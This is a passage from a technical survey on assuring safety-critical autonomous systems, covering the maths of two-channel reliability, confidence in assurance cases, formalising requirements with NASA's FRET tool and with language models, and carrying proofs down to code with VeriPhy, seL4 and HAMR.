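In practice nobody knows the true values, so assessors use estimates, and multiplying these requires a second kind of independence. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers were equally likely to have been careful or careless. Both probabilities would be practically zero if they were careful, and 0.0002 and 0.02 if they were careless. The average estimates are 0.0001 and 0.01, which multiply to one in a million, but the average of the product is two in a million. If the estimates come as confidence limits, a rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids assuming this independence by multiplying the claimed limits and adding the doubts. An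 assessor who is 95 per cent sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent sure that pB is too can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million.

### How a shared mistake defeats the calculation

A wrong requirement can affect both channels at once. Suppose again that a rover's motors stall below 10 per cent charge, but its main program and its formally proven backup are both required only to keep the charge above zero. Both would let the charge fall to 9 per cent, leaving the rover stranded. The proof is valid, but the backup is not perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because perfection means never failing dangerously, regardless of the written specification.

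They allow for shared mistakes by adding a probability C that both channels fail for a common reason. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

If C is 1 in 100,000, the earlier result rises from 1 to 11 in a million, and improving either channel hardly helps. British civil nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 for claims about common causes. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shared requirement is wrong, the two-channel design adds little to a main channel whose chance of failure was already below 1 in 1,000.

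Similar reasoning applies to a simple monitor that watches a complex program. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was fuel elsewhere on board. An independent computer was checking for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. The rules for judging the health of those computers were flawed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, a property that comes from the aircraft's safety case instead of the software's requirements.

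This advice matters for the monitors that Vanda generates from contracts. If a team verifies and monitors a node against the same contract, an error in the contract affects both checks.

False alarms can also be dangerous. In 1997 an Airbus A300 was in a series of stalls when a monitor classified the plane's roll rate as too high to be real and reset part of the electronics. The main displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had checked the specified property correctly, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of the fault the designers wanted to detect.

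### Should anyone trust the numbers?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 ways to calculate confidence in an entire safety argument. They found that nine of them could give implausible answers. Most of the proposals came with a worked example but no experiment or historical study. One method calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. With equal weights, a very low score for the specification and a very high score for the proof would average to medium, although proving that a computation meets the wrong specification does nothing for safety. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

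Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that avoiding numbers has dangers too. They cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which decision makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. But the paper also cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

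They no longer recommend their two earlier methods for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims. With 28 claims, one for each of the rover's requirements, and 99 per cent confidence in each, this gives 75 per cent. The other added up the doubts, which leaves 72 per cent confidence. Both methods always give a low result for a large argument, whatever its structure.

One new method for calculating confidence in an argument takes account of why the argument has several supporting claims. Claims about different circumstances all have to be true, but two verification techniques that address the same concern can support each other. Suppose testing gives 90 per cent confidence that a fault is absent and static analysis gives 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.2, so the combined confidence is 98 per cent. If nothing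 is known about how their errors are related, the only safe figure is 90 per cent, the same as for testing alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby say Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. This addresses the criticism about implausible results, but not the request for experiments. They also treat the numbers as secondary and calculate them only after the argument has passed a logical check and a search for objections.

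### Should anyone trust the argument?

Assurance cases have critics. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review examined its safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the review's verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors", missed the main dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

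Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as those based on the assumption that engineers write them only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) tries to reduce the bias by making the search for objections, called defeaters, a documented part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log of the rover stranded with a flat battery. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as finding that the battery model ignored carpet. Engineers can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. Outside reviewers are also a good defence against the bias, but they usually become involved late.

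Unstated assumptions also need to be made explicit. In Assurance 2.0, engineers first state what they measured, then separately state what they think it means. For example, they might measure that a thousand simulated tours ended with charge remaining, and interpret this to mean that the rover will not run flat in the store. That interpretation needs an explicit condition that the simulated battery drains like the real one.

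Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to measure how informative evidence is: divide its probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. For example, the claim might be that the rover almost never fails, and the alternative that it fails in 1 of 10,000 tours. A thousand clean simulations are only about 1.1 times as likely under the claim as under the alternative, so they barely help to decide between the two. Thirty thousand clean simulations are 20 times as likely. A review that would have approved the design in either case has a ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence for the claim.

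None of this determines how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It found no recommended threshold and concluded that practitioners would have to set their own.

### What standards accept

Some standards list the work that developers must do, while others require an argument that the system is safe. Britain turned to these arguments, called safety cases, after a committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect.

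Aviation still relies heavily on lists of objectives to assure software. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives in the standard DO-178C for the most critical software (Level A), 33 of them requiring independent checking, and 26 for the less critical Level D. He points out that engineers need some measure of how much confidence is lost at the lower levels. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace some tests, although developers still have to test the software on the computer it will run on. Formal methods could therefore already earn some certification credit when four interviewees in the 2013 aerospace survey complained that such methods earned none.

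For road vehicles, Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 paper describes four documents that accept different kinds of evidence:

- **ISO 26262** covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It requires software safety requirements, verification of individual units and of the integrated software, and tests of the embedded software. It also asks for reasons to trust the development tools, and allows arguments from a component's past use. The required rigour depends on how severe a hazard is, how often it could arise and how well a driver could control it.
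- **ISO 21448** covers dangers that arise without any fault, such as a working sensor that cannot cope with fog. It requires verification and validation, and further activities once the vehicle is in use.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both of these to AI components and gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument for them.
- **UL 4600** gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim about an autonomous vehicle.

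ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, as Hobbs notes, so a carmaker already has a document in which proofs, tests and operating records can appear together.

Aviation has gone further in one respect, by giving credit for combining a program with a monitor. Littlewood and Rushby report that, under the aircraft guideline ARP4754 as it stood in 2012, a main program developed to Level C and a monitor developed to Level A could together count as a Level A system. They offer their two-channel result as a mathematical basis for such rules.

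## How do requirements in words become formal specifications?

A proof, tests and a monitor can all be correct and consistent with one another even if the formal specification they share is wrong. Contracts and assurance cases do not solve this problem because they also start from the specification, so someone has to check it against what people need.

### One requirement in FRET

FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) is an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center. It uses fixed rules to translate each sentence written in FRETISH, its restricted form of English, into temporal logic, so the same sentence always gives the same formula.

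Bourbouh and colleagues required their inspection rover to select the charger "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". In FRETISH, this became

if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition

where GRA is the Goal Reasoning Agent. A FRETISH sentence had up to six fields at the time, of which the component, the word "shall" and the response were compulsory.

| Field | Purpose | In this requirement |
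|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes of operation in which the requirement applies | Left out, so it applies in all modes |
| Condition | What triggers the response | if recharge |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | GRA |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| Timing | When the response must hold | immediately |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy goal = chargePosition |

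From this sentence FRET produced the formula

H((recharge ∧ (Y ¬recharge ∨ FTP)) ⇒ goal = chargePosition)

The formula uses past-time operators because the analysis tools the team used next accept only past-time formulas. H ("historically") means at every moment so far, and Y ("yesterday") means at the previous moment. FTP is true only at the first moment of the run. The formula requires the goal to be the charger whenever the flag is on after being off at the previous moment, or is on at the start. Without FTP, the requirement would not apply to a rover that started with its flag on, because the flag would not have changed from off to on.

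As mentioned earlier, the formula applies only at the moment when the flag comes on, which is what "if", "when" and "upon" all mean in FRETISH. This short run satisfies that reading but violates the broader one, which covers the whole time the flag is on:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge flag | off | on | on | on |
| Goal | hot cell | charger | hot cell | hot cell |
| Charger required when the flag comes on | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
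| Charger required while the flag is on | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |

A model checker would accept this run, and so would a monitor generated from the same formula, even though the rover returns to the hot cell with too little charge.

The English is ambiguous because "set to true" can describe a change or a state. The narrower reading would be enough if another requirement made the agent keep its goal until the rover arrived. To express the broader reading, the team could have written "GRA shall always satisfy if recharge then goal = chargePosition", a form they used elsewhere. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) later added a FRET keyword for this reading, "whenever", which applies a requirement at every moment when its condition is true.

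Leaving a field empty can also produce a requirement the user didn't intend. If the user leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually". Without the word "immediately", the rover could satisfy its requirement by selecting the charger an hour after the flag came on.

### What FRETISH could not express

Seven of the rover's 28 requirements needed quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), which FRETISH does not have. One of the seven says that the goal shall be the hottest cell not yet visited when the recharge flag is off. The team wrote "forAll i" as if it were an ordinary variable, then replaced it by hand with a real quantifier after FRET had translated the sentence. The result amounts to this condition for every cell i on the grid:

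¬visited(i) ⇒ heat(goal) ≥ heat(i)

This does not quite match the English, because the formula does not require the goal itself to be unvisited. Suppose the hottest cell is at 80 degrees and the next hottest is at 60. After visiting the 80-degree cell, the rover should move on, but choosing that cell again still satisfies the formula because 80 is greater than 60. Another requirement may rule this out, but this one alone would let the rover visit the same cell forever.

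*FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, also lists quantifiers as a missing feature. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, the team had to use a naming convention to refer to all the engine's sensors at once. Their industrial partner still found the FRETISH requirements much clearer than the originals, and said FRET was useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning".

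### Checking a specification

The most direct way to check a formula is to show people what it allows. FRET explains each requirement in words and with a diagram, and *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a simulator for clarifying subtle points. An engineer who tried the four-step run above would see that the formula allows it.

Other checks, such as those for consistency and realisability, can be done without knowing what the engineer intended. A set of requirements is consistent if at least one run satisfies all of them. It is realisable, a stronger condition, if some system could satisfy all of them whatever its surroundings do. Suppose one requirement sends the rover to the charger when the flag comes on, and another sends it to a particular cell when an operator orders an urgent inspection. These requirements are consistent because a run in which the two events never coincide satisfies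 both, but they are not realisable because no rover can obey both if the events do coincide. The team would have to give one requirement priority or assume that the events never coincide.

A third check looks for vacuity, where a requirement holds only because its condition never arises. If the model's battery is so large that the recharge flag never comes on, even a rover that ignores the flag passes.

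Probabilities can hide the same problem. Suppose an obstacle appears in 1 run out of 1,000 and the robot always hits it. The statement "if an obstacle appears, the robot avoids it" is still true in the 99.9 per cent of runs where none appears. For this reason, when Mavridou and colleagues added a seventh field to FRETISH, for probability, they applied it to the response instead of the whole sentence. The requirement in this example would then fail, because the probability of avoiding an obstacle that has appeared is zero.

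In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) applied FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed. They turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct FRETISH sentences, splitting some requirements and merging others. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. That expert and a FRET expert both reviewed every sentence.

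Much of the discussion was about vague words. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions with the user became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET can show that a number is missing but cannot supply it, so the numbers came from the expert's experience of laboratory experiments. A robot that failed to detect one potential collision in ten would meet the accuracy requirement, and a logical check cannot determine whether that is safe enough.

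The realisability check found a conflict between two requirements. One required the robot to immediately confirm a command if there was any ambiguity or risk. The other required it to use several means of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. The robot cannot meet both requirements when a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed changing the first requirement so that it also requires several means of communication before confirmation. They ran the check again but did not report the result. The change also means that a robot that never confirmed anything would satisfy the first requirement.

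The team ran the check separately on each category of requirement, so it could not find conflicts between categories. It also ignored probabilities and timed out on some groups of requirements. Several other groups failed at the first moment of the run because nobody had stated what was true when the robot started.

Experts still need to compare formulas with the original wording, even when two formulas are identical. One requirement was that the dressing robot listen for the user's voice while it was speaking, and another was that it stop speaking when the user spoke. Both became the same sentence, that the robot stops if it detects speech. A robot that never listened would detect no speech, so it would satisfy the sentence vacuously.

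### Translation by language models

Large language models can translate ordinary English directly into temporal logic, which could save much of this work. The syntax and meaning of their formulas need to be measured separately. A program can immediately check whether a formula parses (obeys the grammar of the logic), but it is much harder to establish whether the formula means what the requirement's author intended.

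Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured the gap between producing well-formed formulas and producing correct ones. They trained a fairly small language model on more than 200,000 requirements paired with formulas, and added automatic checks that reject contradictions and formulas that are always true. On the test set, 93.7 per cent of the model's formulas parsed, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula. The grammar check and the two logical checks together caught 28.4 per cent of the errors, so more than half of all the formulas passed every check but were still wrong.

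In a sample of 100 such errors, 41 were mistakes of scope, such as writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r), where U means "until". Another 28 confused similar temporal operators, and 17 had a wrong, missing or invented basic statement.

General-purpose models did better on a smaller test. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5 mini was right on 63 per cent of first attempts and GPT-5.2 on 83 per cent. Only two errors were syntactic. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), defining a basic statement badly (29) and writing a formula that could be true when the requirement was violated (23).

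One requirement defeated the models in 83 per cent of attempts, although it is short. It allows a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. A typical answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that the automatic mode is on, p means that the override is permitted, and X means "at the next step". This permits the override when neither condition is present, but it says nothing about the times when one is. A system that always permitted the override would satisfy it. The formula leaves out the prohibition, which was the point of the requirement.

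Industrial documents add another difficulty because a sentence's meaning may depend on a table several pages away. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the Sun. Experts could formalise 76 of them, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 27 right when asked directly for formulas.

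They then gave the model a dictionary linking engineers' phrases to program variables, so that "sun is not detected" became flagSP = FALSE, and a set of sentence templates very similar to FRETISH, which fixed rules translated into logic. With both aids, the same model got 67 right, compared with 53 without the dictionary and 41 without the templates. A related system in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) also turns the English into a structured description before translating it into logic, and reached 88.4 per cent accuracy on aerospace requirements.

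The dictionary itself can introduce errors. Ma and colleagues translate "below 0.15 degrees per second continuously for 44.8 seconds" as a counter above 44.8 in one part of their paper and at most 44.8 in another.

A language model can also overlook a requirement. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on three descriptions of robots at work. Gemini had to find the requirements, select those that a model checker could test, and translate them into formulas. It missed 28 of the 71 requirements that the researchers had found by hand, including limits on battery charge and human fatigue in one scenario. Missed requirements are particularly hard to notice because there is no formula to review.

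Each stage was tested separately, with correct input. Gemini captured 60.6 per cent of the requirements at least in part, kept 94.2 per cent of the testable ones, and translated 77.8 per cent correctly. If these errors are independent, only about 44 per cent of the testable requirements would make it through all three stages (0.606 × 0.942 × 0.778 ≈ 0.44).

| Study | Test set | Formulas that parse | Formulas with the intended meaning | How the researchers judged meaning |
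|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | About 21,900 requirements in 13 fields | 93.7% | 27.8% | Automatic comparison with one reference formula |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements, 450 attempts | Over 99% | 63–83% at first attempt | By hand, accepting equivalent formulas |
| Ma and colleagues | 76 satellite requirements | Ensured by fixed rules | 88% with both aids | Against experts' formulas |
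| Tagliaferro and colleagues | 72 queries about three scenarios | 95.8% | 77.8% | 25 exact matches, and 31 more accepted by a language model |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Quansah and Bonnah used the strictest measure, which counts a reasonable alternative reading as an error, and many of their formulas are deeply nested. Tagliaferro and colleagues used the least independent measure, since a language model accepted more than half of the answers they counted as correct. All the models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

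The evidence for an intermediate language is more consistent. Quansah and Bonnah also used one, and accuracy fell from 27.8 to 16.7 per cent when they removed it. A sensible workflow would therefore have a language model draft FRETISH sentences, which engineers can read, and have FRET translate them into logic. Mavridou and colleagues discuss structured English as an intermediate language.

Engineers can also ask a model for several formulas and compare them. Formulas that look different may be equivalent, so counting identical answers is a poor test of agreement. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy on the first attempt but was the least likely to repeat the same formula. An equivalence checker compares two formulas by searching for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. An engineer can then decide whether that run should be allowed, without reading any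 logic. This would expose the two readings of the recharge requirement, but it would miss a mistake that all the formulas share, and many formulas shared a mistake with the manual override.

### Requirements that resist formal statement

Some requirements, such as "detect pedestrians", have no obvious formula. Engineers can instead specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, as Seshia and colleagues suggest, or they can treat the hard concept as a basic statement and require a probability. Mavridou and colleagues used an industrial case study on automated taxiing, take-off and landing that takes the second approach. During automatic take-off, the system must detect any incursion (something on the runway that should not be there) at the next time step with a probability above 0.99.

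This is precise enough for a probabilistic model checker, but it does not define an incursion. A simulator can report whether one is present, but people have to label images recorded on a real runway. The figure also depends on the conditions in which the team measured it, so 99 per cent in clear weather is weak evidence of performance in fog. A 99 per cent detection rate at each step also does not mean that a second or third look will almost certainly succeed, because an aircraft hidden by fog at one step is probably still hidden at the next.

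Traffic rules are also hard to formalise because they depend on where things are as well as when. Spatial logics add operators for position, which make it possible to specify that two cars never occupy the same stretch of lane, or that a car changes lane only if the space beside it is free. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a research programme that uses abstract models of traffic to reason about such situations, including those with ambiguous rules or competing goals. Spatial formulas take the cars' positions as given, so they still rely on perception.

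Social and legal norms usually have exceptions. SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, put the exceptions into a fixed form. For a care robot, a rule might be:

when the resident asks the robot to leave, then it leaves within 30 seconds, unless the resident has fallen, in which case it calls for help

Writing the rule this way forces someone to decide whether privacy or safety comes first. Tools can then check for conflicts with other rules, but they can't determine whether the decision was right, and residents may disagree with it. The robot must also recognise a fall, which is again a problem of perception. Mavridou and colleagues include SLEEC among the existing approaches that cannot express probabilities, so a rule can't directly specify how reliably the robot must recognise a fall.

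Some qualities have no agreed meaning to formalise. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* notes that there are no universally accepted definitions of "transparency" or "explainability". A team could write a formula for "the robot gives a reason within 5 seconds of a question", but a robot that always gave the same useless reason would satisfy it.

It can therefore be better to leave a requirement in words. Tagliaferro and colleagues judged that 19 of their 71 requirements were beyond what their model could check, and Gemini recognised 14 of them. Experts had decided that three of the 79 requirements given to the satellite tool were general summaries with nothing to formalise, but with GPT-4o the tool wrote a formula for all three. Such a formula can make a requirement look verified when nobody has checked whether the system meets it. An assurance case can instead keep the original wording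 and support it with user trials or expert review.

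## How can a guarantee survive from design to running code?

The program on a robot can violate a correct specification even when a model of the robot satisfies it. The guarantee has to carry over from a continuous model of motion to a controller that makes decisions at intervals, then to source code, through a compiler to a processor, and finally to wheels on a floor. An error at any of these steps can break the guarantee, even if the proof about the model is valid.

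### A stopping distance and four ways to lose it

Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at 2 metres per second. It can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and it makes a decision every half second. Before it accelerates, it has to know that it could still stop afterwards. In the worst case it accelerates for the full half second and then brakes:

- While accelerating, it covers 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 1.125 metres and reaches 2.5 metres per second.
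- While braking, it covers 2.5² / (2 × 1) = 3.125 metres.

It therefore needs 4.25 metres. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves a general form of this rule, which lets a robot accelerate only if

distance > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the speed, b the braking power, A the acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The first term is the braking distance from the current speed (2 metres here). The second is what the half second of acceleration adds (2.25 metres), partly as distance covered and partly as extra braking. The proof treats these quantities as symbols, so it applies to any robot that fits the model.

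The same work covers moving obstacles. The robot in the example takes 3 seconds to stop, so a person walking towards it at up to 1 metre per second adds 3 metres, for a total of 7.25 metres. This version guarantees only that the robot has stopped before any contact, so the person can still walk into it.

The table shows how each step could break the rule for the wall.

| Step | Example of an error | Result |
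|---|---|---|
| Continuous model to controller | The designers assume an instant reaction, so the robot brakes 2 metres from the wall | It may coast for half a second first, so it needs 3 metres |
| Controller to source code | A programmer writes A/2 with whole numbers in C, where 1/2 gives 0 | The rule gives 4 metres instead of 4.25 |
| Source code to machine | The program stores speed in micrometres per second, and its square does not fit in 32 bits | On a typical processor the number wraps round, giving a braking distance of 0.7 millimetres instead of 2 metres |
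| Machine to physical world | A wet floor cuts braking power to 0.8 | The robot needs 5.03 metres |

A compiler can also mistranslate correct source code. Testing would probably expose the third error in the table because it is large. The second error matters only if the robot decides to accelerate when it is between 4 and 4.25 metres from an obstacle, so many test drives could miss it.

### VeriPhy: from a proof to machine code

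*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of tools that carries a proof about motion through to machine code. The example is a small wheeled robot that drives so slowly that the team models its speed as changing instantly. This allows a simpler rule, in which the robot keeps driving only if d ≥ εV, where d is the distance to the obstacle, ε is the time between decisions and V is the top speed. At 25 centimetres per second and 0.22 seconds between decisions, the minimum distance is 5.5 centimetres. The team also ran the tools on a model of accelerating motion, which the 4.25-metre rule would need.

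The first step is a proof in KeYmaera X, a proof tool for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The model is a loop in which the controller chooses a speed and the robot then moves according to the equations of motion for at most ε seconds. The controller may use any method to choose a speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and must otherwise stop. The invariant is d ≥ v(ε − t), where t is the time since the last decision, so the robot always has enough room for the rest of the interval.

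In the second step, a tool called ModelPlex derives two checks from the model and its proof. A plus sign marks a new value:

- **Controller check:** (d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0
- **Plant check:** 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The control program can be of any kind, because it does not have to be verified. It proposes a speed, and if the proposal fails the first check, the robot stops instead. If the next sensor readings fail the second check, the plant (the machine and its surroundings) is not behaving like the model. VeriPhy then raises an alarm and hands over to any emergency code the user has supplied, but the guarantee no longer applies.

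ModelPlex also produces a proof that a robot passing both checks stays safe, whereas Vanda's monitors check only whether a node meets its contract.

The third step deals with arithmetic. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, ModelPlex's checks use real numbers, which a computer cannot handle exactly. VeriPhy replaces each number with a pair of 32-bit whole numbers that are certain to lie on either side of it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If rounding leaves the distance between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres and the limit is 5.5, the answer is unknown and the robot stops. A number too large for 32 bits becomes "infinity" instead of wrapping round, so the third error in the table could cause an unnecessary stop but not a false approval.

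Finally, VeriPhy writes the checks in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies.

The team tested the result by giving the robot a faulty control program that sped it up near an obstacle. The robot overrode the program about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of a slow sensor driver, so the checks added little time.

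### What VeriPhy still trusts

VeriPhy uses three proof tools, which would normally enlarge the trusted base. To limit this, Bohrer and colleagues removed KeYmaera X from it. They wrote a program that rechecks KeYmaera X's proofs and proved that program correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. This took about 7,000 lines of proof on top of an existing 15,000, but it does not need repeating for each robot. Rechecking the example takes 6.5 seconds. The following remain in the trusted base:

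- the cores of Isabelle/HOL and another proof assistant, HOL4 (about 12,000 lines), and the definitions that the team translated between them by hand
- the program that reads the proofs in, and the solver for real arithmetic
- the separation in memory between the untrusted control program and the checks
- the processor, and the drivers for the sensors and motors

The user has to write the drivers. A compiler would catch the misspelled variable name in the paper's example of a sensor driver, but it would not catch a driver that returned ten times the true distance.

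The plant check would not catch it either, because it sets only a minimum for the new distance. The robot's laser detected obstacles about 94 per cent of the time. If it missed a wall 3 centimetres away and reported 2 metres, both checks would pass and the robot could keep driving at full speed.

### Measuring the reality gap

Engineers can also measure the reality gap by counting how often the plant check fails. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, using a model of a vehicle that accelerates and steers. They proved that the vehicle obeys the speed limit at each waypoint (safety) and can always reach the waypoint (liveness). The safety proof took 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X and more than 50,000 automatic steps, and the liveness proof took 589 interactions and more than 225,000 automatic steps. The finished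 proofs rerun in under two minutes and apply to a whole class of vehicles.

The team then drove a car in AirSim, a simulator with more detailed physics than the model. They tested up to four control programs on each track and had amateurs drive for comparison.

| Track | Programs: decisions rejected | Programs: plant check failed | Humans: plant check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 0.1–0.5% | 8–37% | 41% |
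| Tight turns, low speed | 1.0–4.7% | 4–19% | 21% |
| Wide curves, about 29 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

The car never violated the safety property. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is true of the two slower tracks, but on the fast one the plant check failed about two-thirds of the time, so the proof guaranteed nothing for most of that drive. The absence of violations during those periods is ordinary test evidence. Driving in the physical world could also be harder than in AirSim, which did not simulate sensor errors.

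Engineers can make the check fail less often by widening the model, but the robot then has to be more cautious. In the stopping example, they could assume a braking power of only 0.5, which would cover most wet floors. The robot would then need 7.4 metres of clear space to accelerate when moving at 2 metres per second, so it could never do this in a 7-metre room. The 2019 study allowed the car to stray up to a metre from its ideal path. A tighter tolerance would have given a stronger guarantee, but the check would have failed more often.

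A plant check can also detect a wrong model too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the robot is 4.3 metres from the wall on a wet floor, with a true braking power of 0.8. The rule allows it to accelerate. Half a second later it brakes, and after another half second it is moving at 2.1 metres per second instead of the expected 2.0. The check can now detect the error, but the brakes are already fully on, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second.

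### Contracts in code, on a verified kernel

VeriPhy protects a single controller and assumes that other programs cannot interfere with its memory. A robot also runs a planner, a vision module and network software, and a fault or an attack in any of them could break that assumption. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is funding work on the rest of the software through a programme called PROVERS. DARPA's *PROVERS* page describes the programme's aim as "proof engineering", or helping developers build software free of certain classes of defects.

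One PROVERS team, led by Collins Aerospace, uses a different method for each layer of the software. According to a company chart (Collins Aerospace, 2025), the methods include contracts for the architecture, automatic proof for application code in Rust, and Isabelle for the operating-system kernel.

The team's main tool for connecting the layers is HAMR, whose development Kansas State University leads. Engineers draw the system's architecture in AADL or SysML and attach contracts in a language called GUMBO. For the stopping rule, a simplified contract might be:

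assume distance ≤ stopping_distance(speed)
guarantee command = brake

HAMR generates a skeleton for each component and the code that lets the components communicate. It also copies the contract into the Rust code as conditions on the component's inputs and outputs, as HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification* explains. Verus, an automatic verifier for Rust, then tries to prove that the finished code meets these conditions. If the contract contains the right formula but the code gives 4 metres instead of 4.25, the proof fails.

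The same contract can serve for testing and monitoring. *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR* describes automatically generated tests for Rust components. According to HAMR's list of papers, an earlier version of this framework, for the language Slang, feeds random values into a component and checks the output against an executable copy of the contract. An abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) reports that by September 2026 HAMR could generate monitors for component contracts, system contracts and temporal-logic formulas. Proof, tests and monitors therefore cannot become inconsistent, unlike in the Curiosity study, where the limits for wind differed.

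The generated system runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart in memory and controls which of them can communicate, so a bug in Vision cannot overwrite the motor controller's data. Vision can still send the controller a wrong answer. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported that proving the kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years. Their proof assumed that the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

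An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, tested this kind of protection on the Little Bird helicopter. DARPA (2025) reports that hired attackers could take over the systems remotely at the start of the programme. At the end they tried again, with the helicopter in the air and two test pilots on board, and failed. This is strong evidence that the protection works against the attacks the team tried, but the security test did not address whether the helicopter would avoid obstacles.

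The kernel's own proofs leave two gaps. The first is between the kernel and the hardware. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that any proof that information doesn't leak through timing relies entirely on assumptions about the hardware. The second is between the kernel and the programs that run on it. A verified program needs an exact description of how the kernel responds to its requests, in a form that its own proof can use. Without one, a correct controller for the stopping rule, running on a correct kernel, would still lack a proof that the two work together as the controller's proof assumes.

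The approach is starting to reach autonomous vehicles. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed an initial integration of seL4 into RapidEdge, mission software for aircraft that includes obstacle avoidance and autonomous behaviours. Certification may also become easier. According to the seL4 Summit (2026) abstracts, the draft European cybersecurity standard for operating systems now accepts formal verification as evidence of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Previously, makers of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

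### Monitors generated from requirements

A team with an existing robot may not want to redesign its architecture. It can generate a monitor from a FRET requirement such as

Controller shall always satisfy if distance <= 4.25 then braking

Ogma, another NASA tool, converts FRET's translation of this sentence into a specification for Copilot. Copilot then generates a monitor in C that runs within strict time limits. *Monitoring ROS2* describes how Ogma can also package the monitor as a ROS 2 node, which reads the robot's messages and publishes any violations. The team can add this node without changing the controller.

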